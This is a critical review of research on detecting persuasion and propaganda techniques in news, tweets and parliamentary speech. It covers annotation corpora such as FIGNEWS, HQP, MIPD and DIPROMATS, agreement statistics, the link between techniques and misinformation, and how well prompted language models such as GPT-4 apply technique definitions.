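The winning Slovene and Russian systems had almost the same detection score, but the Slovene system did far better than flagging everything would have, while the Russian one did only slightly better. The Croatian test had only 74 paragraphs, so its score of .96 is less impressive than it looks. No team scored above .36 in any language when systems had to name the techniques.

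Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) released part of this material in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, with 7,412 spans in 222 documents. They report that annotators had most trouble with whataboutism, red herring, straw man, false equivalence, the oversimplifications and obfuscation. To spot a straw man, annotators have to remember what the other side said much earlier in a debate. Spotting a false equivalence requires "a deep understanding of the underlying issues", which is hard to reconcile with the ban on outside knowledge in the guidelines that these annotators also used.

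The labels carry over between languages to some extent. Piskorski and colleagues tested models on English passages that were already marked, so the models only had to name the technique. A model trained only on the other five languages scored a micro F1 of .489, compared with .565 for one trained on English and .583 for one trained on all six.

Applying a trained model to another kind of text is harder. In *Spotting Persuasion*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 2023 news articles and tested whether it could tell persuasive sentences from neutral ones in Australian election advertisements on Facebook. It was right 59% of the time. About 56% of the sentences were persuasive, so always answering "persuasive" would have done nearly as well. The same type of model trained on fewer than 500 sentences from the advertisements was right 82% of the time. The two sets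 of labels followed different schemes, which may account for part of the gap.

### Why "persuasion"?

The name "persuasion techniques" first appeared in the title of the 2021 meme competition. Its organisers, Dimitrov and colleagues, introduce the name without comment and also apply it to their 2020 task, which they call "Detection of Persuasion Techniques in News Articles" although its published title has "Propaganda". Elsewhere in the 2021 paper they still write of "22 propaganda techniques" and define a smear as damaging a reputation "by propounding negative propaganda".

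The 2023 corpus paper gives no reason for the change either. It says only that research on persuasion and research on propaganda overlap. The guidelines come closest to an explanation, saying in a parenthesis that the two differ in their goals and techniques, but they don't say how. The difference in techniques cannot be large, since the guidelines derive most of the 23 from the 2020 propaganda list. In the annotation software, the practice project was called "Propaganda" and the official one "Persuasion techniques", but annotators in the official project still had to select a layer called "Propaganda Technique".

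Meguellati and colleagues, who were not among the organisers, see propaganda and persuasion as two fields that researchers had long conflated and that gradually separated, with the 2023 competition as the turning point. But the change had begun two years earlier, and they still describe persuasion as a key element of propaganda, so they do not treat the fields as fully separate. Slavic NLP's 2025 *Call for Participation in Shared Task* distinguishes the terms more usefully, with "persuasion" for the techniques and "propaganda" for the sources. It announces an analysis of persuasion techniques in parliamentary debates and in "Disinformation- and Propaganda-oriented Social Media".

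The new name no longer implies that a passage is propaganda because it uses a technique on the list. This change became hard to avoid once researchers turned to parliaments, where persuading people is part of the job. In the 2026 corpus, annotators found at least one technique in half of the sentences from the Bulgarian parliament and 46% of those from the Polish one. The share was 24% in the 2019 test articles, which came mostly from websites chosen for being propagandistic. These figures make it very awkward to call everything on the list propaganda, but they do not show that members of parliament are twice as manipulative as those websites, because the lists, annotators and kinds of text were different.

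"Persuasion" is too broad a word for what the labels cover, because giving someone good evidence is also persuasion and has no label. Piskorski and colleagues describe many of the techniques as flawed reasoning, and others as emotional triggers that secure agreement when factual support is weak or missing. This is close to Miller's old formula for propaganda. Meguellati and colleagues define persuasion as influence through dialogue and reasoning that respects people's freedom to choose, which straw men and smears hardly fit. One of the six groups is still called manipulative wording, and the 2023 corpus is partly meant for identifying manipulation attempts and deceptive content. The researchers dropped the word "propaganda" from the title without deciding whether a labelled passage has anything wrong with it.

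Menzner and Leidner keep the word "propaganda" and argue for judging a sentence by the techniques it uses rather than the side it takes. They start from how people use words like "biased". In a 2018 British poll, 22% of respondents thought the BBC was biased to the left and 18% to the right. Of those who called themselves left-wing, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one, and right-wing respondents showed roughly the reverse pattern. If people call coverage biased because they dislike its position, their ratings on a left-right scale will mostly reflect their own politics.

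This is a good argument against rating outlets by their politics, but judgements about technique may have the same problem. Even an annotator who sets aside whether she supports Ukraine has to decide whether "Russian invasion" is an emotional phrase or the name of an event, and people on different sides of the war will answer differently.

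## Whether techniques identify propaganda

Menzner and Leidner propose judging a sentence by its techniques, but anyone looking for propaganda must still decide whether a text that uses these techniques is propaganda. Some researchers treat a single technique as enough to make a text propaganda. Others assume only that techniques are evidence of propaganda, to be weighed with other evidence.

*ProBel*, the Arabic and English corpus of 2026, uses the stronger assumption as its labelling rule. An item counts as propagandistic if it has at least one annotated technique, and as non-propagandistic otherwise. The label therefore depends heavily on length. If one sentence in twenty uses a technique, independently of the sentences around it, a single sentence has a 5% chance of counting as propagandistic, while an article of 40 sentences has a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, chance. Techniques probably cluster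 in real articles, which would lower the figure, but a long and fairly restrained article would still often be labelled propagandistic.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that relies on the weaker assumption. The tool highlights sentences that its classifier identifies as using any of the 23 techniques and presents them as a "credibility signal". The classifier has a macro F1 of only 23.7 across nine languages, so many of the highlights are probably wrong.

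Even correct highlights are evidence of propaganda only if the technique occurs more often in propaganda than elsewhere. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates:

odds of propaganda after seeing the technique = odds before × (rate in propaganda / rate in other texts)

Suppose that one article in ten is propaganda, and that a technique occurs in 90% of propagandistic articles and 60% of the others. Of 1,000 articles, 90 propagandistic ones and 540 others would contain the technique, so finding it in an article would raise the probability that the article is propaganda from 10% to about 14%. To measure the real rates, somebody has to decide which articles are propaganda without using the techniques.

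### Corpora with other criteria

Several groups have tried to decide whether a text is propaganda on grounds other than its techniques. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) asked teams for an overall judgement of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza. *HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators for an overall judgement of tweets about the war in Ukraine, but told them whose propaganda to look for. In *MIPD* (Modzelewski, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2024), fact-checkers labelled the author's intention in Polish web articles. *Overview of DIPROMATS 2023* (Moral, Marco and colleagues) used the speaker's role as its starting point, collecting tweets only from diplomats and other authorities.

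In the table, kappa is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Corpus | Instruction | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGNEWS | Write your own guidelines, then choose "propaganda", "not propaganda", "unclear" or "not applicable" | Kappa 0.40 within teams, 0.19 between teams | 46.1% of labels are "propaganda" |
| HQP | Apply Miller's definition, but count only pro-Russian content | Kappa 0.71 | 15.4% of 30,000 tweets are propaganda |
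| MIPD | Decide whether the article is disinformation; if so, name the intentions behind it | 99.69% consensus after discussion | 32.5% of 15,356 articles are disinformation |
| DIPROMATS | Look for 15 techniques; one makes the tweet propagandistic | Kappa 0.86 on whether any technique is present | 23.4% of English tweets and 19.6% of Spanish ones are propagandistic |

The percentages in the last column do not show how common propaganda is, because the researchers chose their material in different ways. Maarouf and colleagues, for instance, oversampled tweets with suspicious phrases.

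### Overall judgement

The FIGNEWS posts came from verified accounts and were in Arabic, English, French, Hebrew and Hindi. Annotators saw the text and machine translations, but not who had posted it. Six teams with 51 annotators took part in the propaganda task, and annotators from different teams chose the same label only about half the time.

Thorough guidelines did not guarantee agreement among a team's annotators. Zaghouani and colleagues scored each team's guidelines against a checklist of eight points, such as giving examples and explaining how to handle ambiguous posts. The Narrative Navigators team's guidelines satisfied all eight, but its annotators agreed hardly more than chance would produce (0.13). The Sina team's guidelines satisfied only three, but its annotators reached 0.65. According to the team's own paper, *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), they were lawyers with extensive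 training. Yet Sina also had the lowest agreement with the other teams, so its annotators evidently shared an idea of propaganda that the other teams did not.

The propaganda labels were also linked to which side a post was biased against. Sixteen teams labelled the posts for bias, and Zaghouani and colleagues compared the bias and propaganda labels on 1,800 posts. The number of teams that called a post biased against Palestine correlated at 0.74 with the number that called it propaganda. For bias against Israel, the correlation was −0.07. Posts biased against Palestine may have been more propagandistic, but the annotators may also have been quicker to see propaganda from one side. Teams chose to take part, possibly with existing views on the war, and a post's original language could have hinted at its source. Almost 60% of the labels on Hebrew posts were "propaganda", compared with 42–46%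 for the other languages.

Some of the printed examples suggest that annotators considered more than the wording. All six teams called a post propaganda when it urged people to fight until "the Hamas Nazis" were destroyed, and a technique annotator would have found plenty to mark in it. All six also applied the label to a much more measured French post, which said that the war was against Hamas rather than the people of Gaza and that "we" were taking steps to protect civilians. The word "we" shows that the source is Israeli, which presumably influenced the verdict. The teams split evenly over a Hindi post reporting that Israel was now targeting southern Gaza and that even hospitals had not escaped.

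Agreement on HQP was much higher, partly because the instructions told annotators what to count as propaganda. Annotators read Miller's definition, which requires deliberate design, and then a list of rules. The rules count misinformation that favours the Russian government as propaganda, along with pro-Russian slogans and hashtags. Propaganda that favours anyone else "is not regarded as propaganda here". Maarouf and colleagues revised the instructions three times, until agreement in a trial passed 0.8. They also discarded and repeated 7.5% of the batches because the two annotators had agreed too little or had made too many mistakes on check questions. The resulting labels for pro-Russian messages are consistent, but this does not mean that the annotators would have agreed on what propaganda is if the researchers had left the question open.

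### Intention

Modzelewski and colleagues defined disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information that somebody promotes to cause public harm or make a profit, a definition they took from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Five professional fact-checkers applied it, and at least two read each article independently. They chose from nine malicious intentions, such as causing panic or weakening international alliances.

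Each intention on the list is a generalisation from narratives that recur in disinformation, so the fact-checkers inferred an article's intention from its claims, without direct evidence of what its author wanted. The consensus figure of 99.69% is weak evidence of how clear the intentions were, because it includes every article on which the fact-checkers reached agreement in a meeting.

Other projects treat intention differently. *POLygraph* (2024), another Polish dataset, asks annotators whether they think the author knows that the information is false. *PCoT* (2025) acknowledges in its guidelines that intention can usually "only be presumed", and counts any false or manipulative information as disinformation. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) still labels intention, applying six categories to English texts.

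MIPD's annotators labelled eleven manipulation techniques, but only in articles they had already classed as disinformation. The corpus therefore cannot show whether credible articles use these techniques less often. Modzelewski and colleagues link manipulation to malicious intent by definition. They assume that manipulation is always malicious, but allow that persuasion techniques may not be, as when somebody uses them to get people to stop smoking.

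### Role and conduct

DIPROMATS selects tweets by the speaker's role, but that role doesn't determine which tweets count as propaganda. Chinese, Russian, American and European Union authorities posted the tweets between January 2020 and March 2021. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.56 on the individual techniques in a first sample. After a detailed discussion and a revision of the criteria, they reached 0.86 on a second sample when deciding only whether a tweet used any technique.

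Moral and colleagues adopt Jowett and O'Donnell's definition, which requires propaganda to be systematic. They add that its features may be visible only through "systematic long-term observation", but their annotators judged one tweet at a time. More than three quarters of the tweets were labelled not propagandistic, although a long run of pleasant posts from an embassy could well be part of a systematic propaganda effort. By contrast, one example of bandwagoning is a tweet that praises Germany for acting against Hezbollah and asks other EU members to "follow suit". Open requests like this from one government to others are a normal part of diplomacy.

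The European Union's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is closer to Jowett and O'Donnell's definition because it concerns conduct. It covers intentional, coordinated manipulative activity, whether or not the content is false. *Recommendations for future parliamentarians on how to respond to FIMI* (Sijer and Pokora, 2024) describes the concept as an interpretation of parts of "active measures", the Soviet Union's term for its Cold War propaganda, disinformation and influence operations.

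An accurate, politely worded article could belong to such an operation if, for example, a network of fake accounts spread it. The evidence would be in the accounts' ownership, payments or posting times, so an annotator who has only the article cannot apply this criterion, however good the guidelines are.

### Do techniques occur more often in propaganda?

HQP comes closest to allowing a direct comparison, because its annotators judged propaganda without being asked about techniques. The corpus also has technique labels, but a program assigned them from a list of phrases. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) re-examined some of the posts and found techniques the program had missed. It also discusses a text that uses techniques associated with propaganda but has no clear manipulative intent.

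Maarouf and colleagues also counted emotional words, a rough substitute for loaded language. They counted them in the tweets about Ukraine and in two smaller sets of 1,000 tweets each, one on anti-Muslim propaganda in India and one on Chinese propaganda about the Uyghurs. The figures are the average percentage of words in a tweet that are emotional.

| Subject | Negative emotion, propaganda | Negative emotion, other tweets | Anger, propaganda | Anger, other tweets |
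|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | 4.11 | 3.80 | 2.54 | 2.41 |
| Muslims in India | 2.88 | 3.40 | 1.52 | 2.12 |
| Uyghurs in China | 2.57 | 1.56 | 1.12 | 0.76 |

The difference for Ukraine is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and it is statistically significant because the sample is so large. For India, the propagandistic tweets were calmer than the other tweets. Maarouf and colleagues nevertheless conclude that negative emotional language is prominent in propaganda across the three subjects, but their figures for India contradict this.

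Another problem with the Ukraine comparison is that the instructions class even a furious and dishonest pro-Ukrainian tweet as one of the "other tweets". The figures therefore compare pro-Russian propaganda with everything else people wrote about the war. Given one propagandistic tweet and one other tweet, the trained classifier ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, but it could have achieved much of this by recognising which side a tweet supported.

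Transfer experiments by Wang and colleagues give a rough estimate of the ratio for news articles. About half of the test articles came from propagandistic outlets, so the detector's recall of 99.4% and precision of 51.1% imply that it also flagged around 95% of the other articles. Dividing 99.4% by 95% gives a ratio of about 1.05, which means a flag would raise a 10% probability of propaganda to only 10.4%. The same calculation for tweets gives a ratio of about 1.3. These ratios reflect the detector's mistakes and faults in the outlet labels, as well as how weakly the techniques indicate propaganda. They are also based only on whether the detector flagged a text, and the number of techniques per thousand words might separate the two groups of articles better.

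Comparing such rates between outlets requires separating opinion from reporting. A site that publishes mostly columns will probably use more loaded language than a news agency, even if its columns mislead nobody. The high rates in the Bulgarian and Polish parliaments are an extreme case of this, because speeches there are open advocacy. The PTC is poorly suited to comparing outlets because it has few articles from outlets not rated propagandistic.

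### Techniques and misinformation

Other researchers have instead looked for a link between techniques and falsehood. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, described the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers reduced the resulting 28,000 descriptions to 48 strategies.

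They then compared their strategies with the 23 techniques of the 2023 list. Thirteen techniques have a direct counterpart among the strategies, seven have a partial one, and appeal to hypocrisy, red herring and conversation killer have none. The partial matches include loaded language and name calling, the two most common labels in the PTC.

This is a comparison of definitions, and some of the matches are loose. Guo and colleagues count doubt as a direct match for "appeal to suspicion", which means hinting at hidden motives or conspiracies without concrete evidence. But the standard example of doubt, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?", contains no hint of a conspiracy.

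Emotional appeal occurs in 64.7% of the claims, appeal to authority in 50.2% and appeal to fear in 30.0%. Since fact-checkers rated more than three quarters of the claims false or misleading, these figures roughly indicate how common the strategies are in misinformation, rather than in propaganda. There is no matching count for ordinary accurate news, which also often cites authorities, so the figures don't show whether the strategies are more common in misinformation.

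Many common strategies in the claims have no counterpart among the 23 techniques:

| Strategy | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| False attribution: citing a reputable source for false or misleading information | 23.7% |
| Cherry-picking: selecting data that fit and ignoring the rest | 20.4% |
| Lack of context | 11.4% |
| Unverified claims | 11.3% |
| Misrepresentation | 5.3% |
| Fabrication | 1.2% |

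Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in material. Technique lists describe rhetoric in news content, "which need not be false", whereas misinformation often also distorts or fakes the evidence. They are probably right, but another reason is that the rule that kept card stacking off the 2019 list would also exclude cherry-picking and false attribution, however often they appeared in the articles.

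Guo and colleagues also tested whether describing the strategies to a language model helps it judge claims. GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of 240 false claims and 40 true ones on a scale from 1 to 7. All the claims concerned events after its training data ended. Without a description of the strategies, it rated the true claims 0.77 points higher on average than the false ones. The gap grew to 1.61 points with the description, and to 2.06 with an added reminder that using a strategy does not make a claim false.

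A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows why the reminder matters. On claims about which it reported no factual knowledge, its gap fell from 0.88 to 0.44 when it read about the strategies alone, because it became more suspicious of true claims. With the reminder, the gap rose to 1.96. (In a parallel trial with human readers, the average effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.)

This somewhat supports the weaker assumption, since strategies helped both models once they had the reminder. But GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models may have picked up differences between machine-written persuasion and ordinary news. The experiment also doesn't concern propaganda as such, which can be true. *ExTax* (2026) takes a similar approach to detecting disinformation, using the six groups of techniques together with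 emotions and people's roles in a story.

The techniques also affect audiences differently. *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*, a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that people use such techniques to promote both facts and falsehoods. In its experiments, appeals to authority and black-and-white reasoning increased agreement with misinformation, while many techniques reduced agreement with accurate information. A score that adds up all the techniques in an article ignores these differences.

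### A false alarm and a miss

Technique labels still have advantages over the other criteria. They give readers something specific to dispute, which was an aim of the 2019 list, whereas a FIGNEWS annotator's verdict is the single word "propaganda". The definitions can also apply equally to every speaker. DIPROMATS illustrates its techniques with a tweet calling the United States the gravest threat to global security and another calling Joe Biden's response to swine flu "pathetic". Under HQP's instructions, no lie told on behalf of Ukraine could count as propaganda. An even-handed list of techniques is clearly better for comparing how governments argue.

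The objection is that the labels flag open advocacy but miss propaganda that is calm, selective or invented. HQP contains a good example of each mistake.

One tweet calls for an end to "RUSSIAN AGGRESSION", the closing of the sky over Ukraine and Russia's exclusion from the Security Council, and ends with the hashtags #StopPutin and #StopRussia. An annotator using the 2023 list could mark the hashtags as slogans and "aggression" as loaded language. The tweet would then count as propaganda under the rule that one technique is enough to make a text propaganda.

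HQP labels the tweet as not propaganda, but its instructions exclude anything on Ukraine's side, so that label is weak evidence that the detector was wrong. The tweet itself is better evidence, because it makes its demands openly, nobody could mistake it for neutral reporting, and Russia had in fact attacked Ukraine. Ross would find no obvious defect in it, and Walton would not object to open advocacy. For a reader who wants a warning about deception, the detector's propaganda label is a false alarm.

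The other tweet reads "Xinjiang people smile brightly, embracing life's pleasures", calls contentment the greatest wealth, and has hashtags including #happylife and #smiles. HQP's annotators labelled it propaganda. Their instructions for this subject listed "beautifying the current situation in Xinjiang" as typical of Chinese propaganda, along with denials that the government holds Uyghurs in camps and forces them to work.

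A keen annotator might mark the tweet's proverb about contentment as a slogan, but would find little else to label. The same tweet about Tuscany would be a harmless remark about a pleasant place. The Xinjiang version is suspicious because of what the reader knows about the region, and perhaps because of who posted it and how many similar tweets appeared that week. The technique guidelines require a detector to ignore the speaker and outside facts, so it has to treat the two versions alike.

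An invented casualty figure in the style of a news agency would also escape detection, because annotators are told not to check facts. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* recommends adding fact-checking to technique labels, and MIPD's fact-checkers labelled cherry-picking and misleading quotation, spending an average of 30 minutes on each disinformative article. Fact-checking would catch the casualty figure but not the tweet about Xinjiang, because some people there no doubt do smile.

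## Language models given the definitions as instructions

Researchers trained the classifiers of 2020 on labelled passages, without the definitions. With a large language model such as GPT-4, a researcher can instead write a definition into the prompt, the instructions that accompany the article, and ask the model to list the passages that fit. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt has no worked examples, one-shot if it has one, and few-shot if it has several.

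The wording of the definition therefore becomes part of the system. An editor who wants "doubt" to cover only unfounded insinuation can add a sentence to the prompt and get different results the same day. With a trained classifier, somebody would first have to relabel hundreds of passages. Loose wording also causes more problems with a language model, because the model relies only on the prompt and what it learned about "doubt" in training. Human annotators who find a definition too broad can agree on a narrower reading in their meetings, even if they never write it down.

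### Six techniques, three models

In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*, Jose and Greenstadt (2024) tested January and February 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on the PTC. Each prompt named one of six common techniques, gave its 2019 definition, and told the model to return every phrase that fit the definition, with an explanation. Some prompts also included an example or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers wrote several versions of most prompts and reported results for the best-performing one.

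GPT-4 did slightly better than the other two. These are its zero-shot results. The last column divides recall by precision, which gives roughly the number of passages the model marked for each gold span.

| Technique | Precision | Recall | Marks per gold span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name calling | 21% | 39% | 2 |
| Flag-waving | 5% | 18% | 3 |
| Loaded language | 11% | 39% | 4 |
| Appeal to fear | 5% | 43% | 8 |
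| Doubt | 5% | 46% | 10 |
| Exaggeration, minimization | 4% | 53% | 12 |

GPT-4's best average F1 with any prompt was 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jose and Greenstadt compare this with 0.67 for ApplicaAI's system from the 2020 competition and conclude that language models perform inadequately. The comparison is almost certainly unfair. GPT-4 had to find the passages itself, whereas ApplicaAI's scores appear to come from technique classification, where the organisers supplied them. The 0.60 that Jose and Greenstadt give ApplicaAI for exaggeration is about what it scored on that task's development set. Their other baseline, a network that the makers of the PTC trained in 2019 to find and name techniques together, averaged 0.14. GPT-4, given a definition and at most an example, therefore did about as well as a system trained on the corpus for the same task.

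*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) cites two more papers from 2024, by Hasanain and colleagues and by Szwoch and colleagues, in which prompted language models did much worse than trained classifiers.

Later comparisons test newer models on easier tasks. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, only required a model to identify which of the fourteen techniques occurred somewhere in an article. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1, 63.62, just ahead of a smaller model they had trained on the corpus. They present this as better than the winning score of 2020, but the 2020 systems had to name the technique in each passage. They also call 63.62 a macro average, although the scores they report for Gemini on the fourteen techniques average about 52. Article-level scoring inflates results for loaded language in particular (0.94 for Gemini), because nearly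 every article in the corpus contains some and "yes" is nearly always right.

The published prompt contains no definitions and doesn't name the fourteen techniques, so the models had to rely on their training to produce the list. Some could do so, which suggests that their training data included the SemEval task. Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that it may have included the test data too.

Piskorski and colleagues prompted five models from 2024 and 2025 to sort sentences from Bulgarian, Polish and Russian texts into the six broad groups of techniques. No model had a micro-averaged F1 above 0.40 in any language. The models usually did best on attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and much worse on distraction.

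All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform with the same prompts.

### Changing the definition

If the definition is part of the system, changing it should change the labels. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested this by having a model label the same texts under two competing definitions of a concept. Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label changes. Since any rewording might alter a few labels, they also paraphrased definitions without changing the requirements. The share of labels that change under paraphrase is the paraphrase floor. If a new definition changes 20 labels in 100 and a paraphrase changes 5, the best estimate of the new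 definition's effect is the difference, 15 percentage points.

One study tested six concepts, including hate speech, terrorism and fake news but not propaganda, on three recent models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Replacing one definition of a concept with another changed between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, and paraphrasing a definition changed between 1.4% and 22.2%. Replacement had the larger effect for every concept and model, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.0. Even a routine revision, from the 2021 to the 2024 definition used by a project that counts American protests, lowered the share of texts the models counted as protests by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points.

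The 61.0% figure for Claude Sonnet 5 on fake news should be interpreted with caution. The texts were single-sentence claims, but some of the definitions depend on facts about the outlet, which a single sentence doesn't contain. Under most of the prompts, the model gave practically every text the same label, so a new definition could change the label on the whole set. Technique definitions that mention the target audience or a deliberate purpose also depend on information missing from the text. Mamaev and colleagues let the model answer "indeterminate" in such cases, an option that Jose and Greenstadt's prompts lacked.

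A label's name may also influence a model more than its definition does. Mamaev and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which fuller instructions raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers attached the names to the wrong definitions, every method they tried scored below 0.20. The mismatched names would not have affected a model that relied only on the definitions. Human annotators on the 2023 European project also tended to rely on the names more than the definitions.

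Doubt would be a good technique to test in this way. A model could label the same articles under the 2019 definition and the narrower 2023 one, with a paraphrase of each as a control. The results would show whether the new wording stops the model from marking fair scrutiny as doubt, or whether the model marks the same sentences under both definitions because the label is still called "doubt".

Smaller changes to a prompt also affect the labels a model chooses. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* gave a Llama model the technique definitions with an example of each, and shuffled their order at random for five runs. The model's label was the same in all five runs for 81% of the passages and varied for the other 19%. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it found, its recall rose from 71% to 95%, but its precision fell from 54% to 37%. It named about 2.6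 techniques for every one in the gold labels, up from about 1.3.

### Reasoning selected by its score

*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, from October 2026, tries to get better explanations by using the gold labels to select them. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The method, ReCoT, works like this:

1. A language model, Mistral Small 3.2, reads each training article, reasons about whether it uses a given technique, and then marks spans.
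2. A program scores the spans by how much of their text overlaps the gold spans.
3. For each article, the program picks the reasoning from two other articles and puts it in the prompt as examples. The model then reasons about the article again and marks new spans.
4. If the new spans score higher, the program keeps the new reasoning and discards the old. It also becomes a little more likely to use that reasoning as an example for other articles.
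5. The program repeats this for 25 rounds. To analyse a new article, it puts a few pieces of the surviving reasoning in the prompt.

The paper tests ReCoT on the PTC and on its own corpus of Indian news. The 1,266 articles in the Indian corpus come from an earlier project, *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025), and cover the protests over India's citizenship law and the farmers' protests. The corpus has 3,922 spans, or about three per article, compared with seventeen in the PTC. Smears account for 22% of these spans and loaded language for 9%, whereas loaded language makes up a third of the spans marked in 2019.

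The table gives the average F1 for overlapping text. GEPA is an existing method that rewrites prompts automatically. Fine-tuning means training the model further on the labelled articles.

| Method | Indian news | PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 0.263 | 0.187 |
| Mistral, one example | 0.318 | 0.200 |
| GEPA with Mistral | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| ReCoT, best version | 0.364 | 0.200 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 0.412 | 0.235 |

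ReCoT clearly helped on the Indian articles. On the PTC, 25 rounds of refinement did no better than putting one example in the prompt. The paper's explanation is that the PTC covers varied subjects, so an article on the American military might come with examples about Iran or a plague in Madagascar. This is hard to believe, because in another of its experiments Mistral scored higher on PTC articles when the prompts contained reasoning about Indian protests, which is even further from their subjects (0.185 to 0.224, compared with 0.155 to 0.172 with reasoning from the PTC itself). A more likely explanation is that the PTC's labels are less consistent, so reasoning selected for matching them reflects arbitrary choices by the annotators.

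The Indian corpus, unlike the PTC, also has a human score on a similar scale. Pairs of annotators reached an average F1 of 0.63 against each other. This suggests that the systems do not yet match human annotators, but the figure is based on 20 articles with 46 spans. The researchers had deliberately included borderline cases, which lowers agreement, and the annotators had trained together until they agreed well enough, which raises it.

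Nine experts rated 83% of the final, refined reasoning samples "good" at sticking to the definition of the right technique, compared with none of the initial samples. But these experts had annotated the corpus, and the program had kept whatever reasoning led to their labels, so their agreement with it is unsurprising.

Selecting reasoning this way doesn't ensure that it applies the definition. If annotators marked a plain phrase because they disliked the speaker, reasoning that finds some strong emotion in the phrase would raise the score, and the program would keep it. The explanations in *ProBel*'s corpus depend even more directly on the labels, because a model writes them after being told the techniques and spans. A system trained on such explanations learns to justify the annotators' decisions, including the doubtful ones.

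### When the model marks first

Language models can also assist human annotators. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* compares two rounds of annotation on tweets that HQP's annotators had labelled as Russian propaganda. In both rounds, three people chose the main technique in each tweet. In the second, they also saw passages that Llama 3.3 70B had marked and the technique it had assigned to each passage.

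| | Unaided | With the model's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, techniques | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, three broad categories | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Tweets on which all three chose the same technique | 8% | 48% |
| Average time per tweet | 152 seconds | 41 seconds |

The gains are large, but the model's help was not the only difference between the two rounds. The first round used a random sample of tweets. The second excluded tweets in which the model had found no techniques and balanced the rest by the model's labels. The researchers also replaced their most experienced annotator. The other two had gained practice in the first round, which may account for some of the time saved.

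The annotators only chose a label for the whole tweet and could not correct the model's spans, so "hybrid" does not mean that people verified the spans. The researchers hid the model's own choice for the tweet to avoid influencing the annotators, but the labels on the passages revealed it fairly often. In tweets with at least three marked passages, the label of the first one matched the model's overall choice 77% of the time. The majority's choice agreed with the hidden one at a kappa of 0.84, well above the annotators' agreement with one another. Some difference is natural because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion, but this is also what one would expect if three people had started from the same suggestions and mostly accepted them.

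Annotators who agree because they have seen the same marks may have adopted the model's threshold along with its labels. To test this, researchers could give the same tweets to one group with the marks and another without, or add some wrong marks and count how many the annotators leave in place. Omissions are a particular risk because an annotator in a hurry can reject a bad mark but is less likely to search an unmarked text for something the model missed. The model found nothing in 94 tweets, but the researchers judged that 30 of these used a fairly clear technique or slant. For a corpus like the PTC, where annotators overlooked a good deal, a model that marks too much would probably help more than one that marks too little.

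The result also undermines the finding by Stähelin and colleagues that people agree better on techniques than on intentions. The agreement of 0.59 they report for techniques matches the figure from the assisted round. Without assistance, agreement on techniques was 0.12, lower than the 0.31 they report for intentions, although the samples differ.

After the second round, the researchers trained four smaller models on the Llama model's labels, without any human labels. Measured against Llama's labels, the best of them had an F1 score of 67% for identifying spans, but only 40% when the technique also had to match. These scores measure how well the small models imitate Llama, so a small model that applied "doubt" correctly would lose points wherever Llama had applied it too broadly.

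### When the model and the gold label disagree

When the model marks a passage that the annotators did not, the model may be wrong, the annotators may have overlooked a technique, or the passage may be a borderline case on which the two apply different thresholds. Precision counts all three as errors. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that GPT-4 may have found techniques the annotators missed, which is reasonable because many gold spans were at first noticed by only one annotator.

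The paper's own figures show that annotators' omissions can't be the main explanation for GPT-4's extra marks. For exaggeration, GPT-4 marked about twelve passages for each gold span and found about half of the gold spans. If the annotators had overlooked one exaggeration for every one they marked, and GPT-4 had found all the overlooked ones, about 1.5 of every twelve marks would be correct, or one in eight.

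Some of the rest were surely mistakes. Stähelin and colleagues found that four smaller models, prompted without training, reacted to words like "nazi" and "genocide" in tweets about Ukraine, often labelling a tweet propaganda even when it reported or criticised such language. Training on just 210 labelled tweets greatly reduced this. In the Indian corpus, a model marked the words "unlawful" and "not legally correct" in a passage the annotators had not marked, and missed a sentence that mocked a promise of citizenship as "just a lollipop".

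But the most likely reason for many of GPT-4's doubt labels is that it applied a lower threshold than the annotators. They had the same broad definition but marked only about one passage per article, perhaps because they were looking for unfair doubt. If so, GPT-4 followed the written instructions more closely than they did and scored lower as a result. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the gold labels brought it closer to the annotators' practice, raising its precision on doubt from 6% to about 22% and lowering its recall from 32% to 13%.

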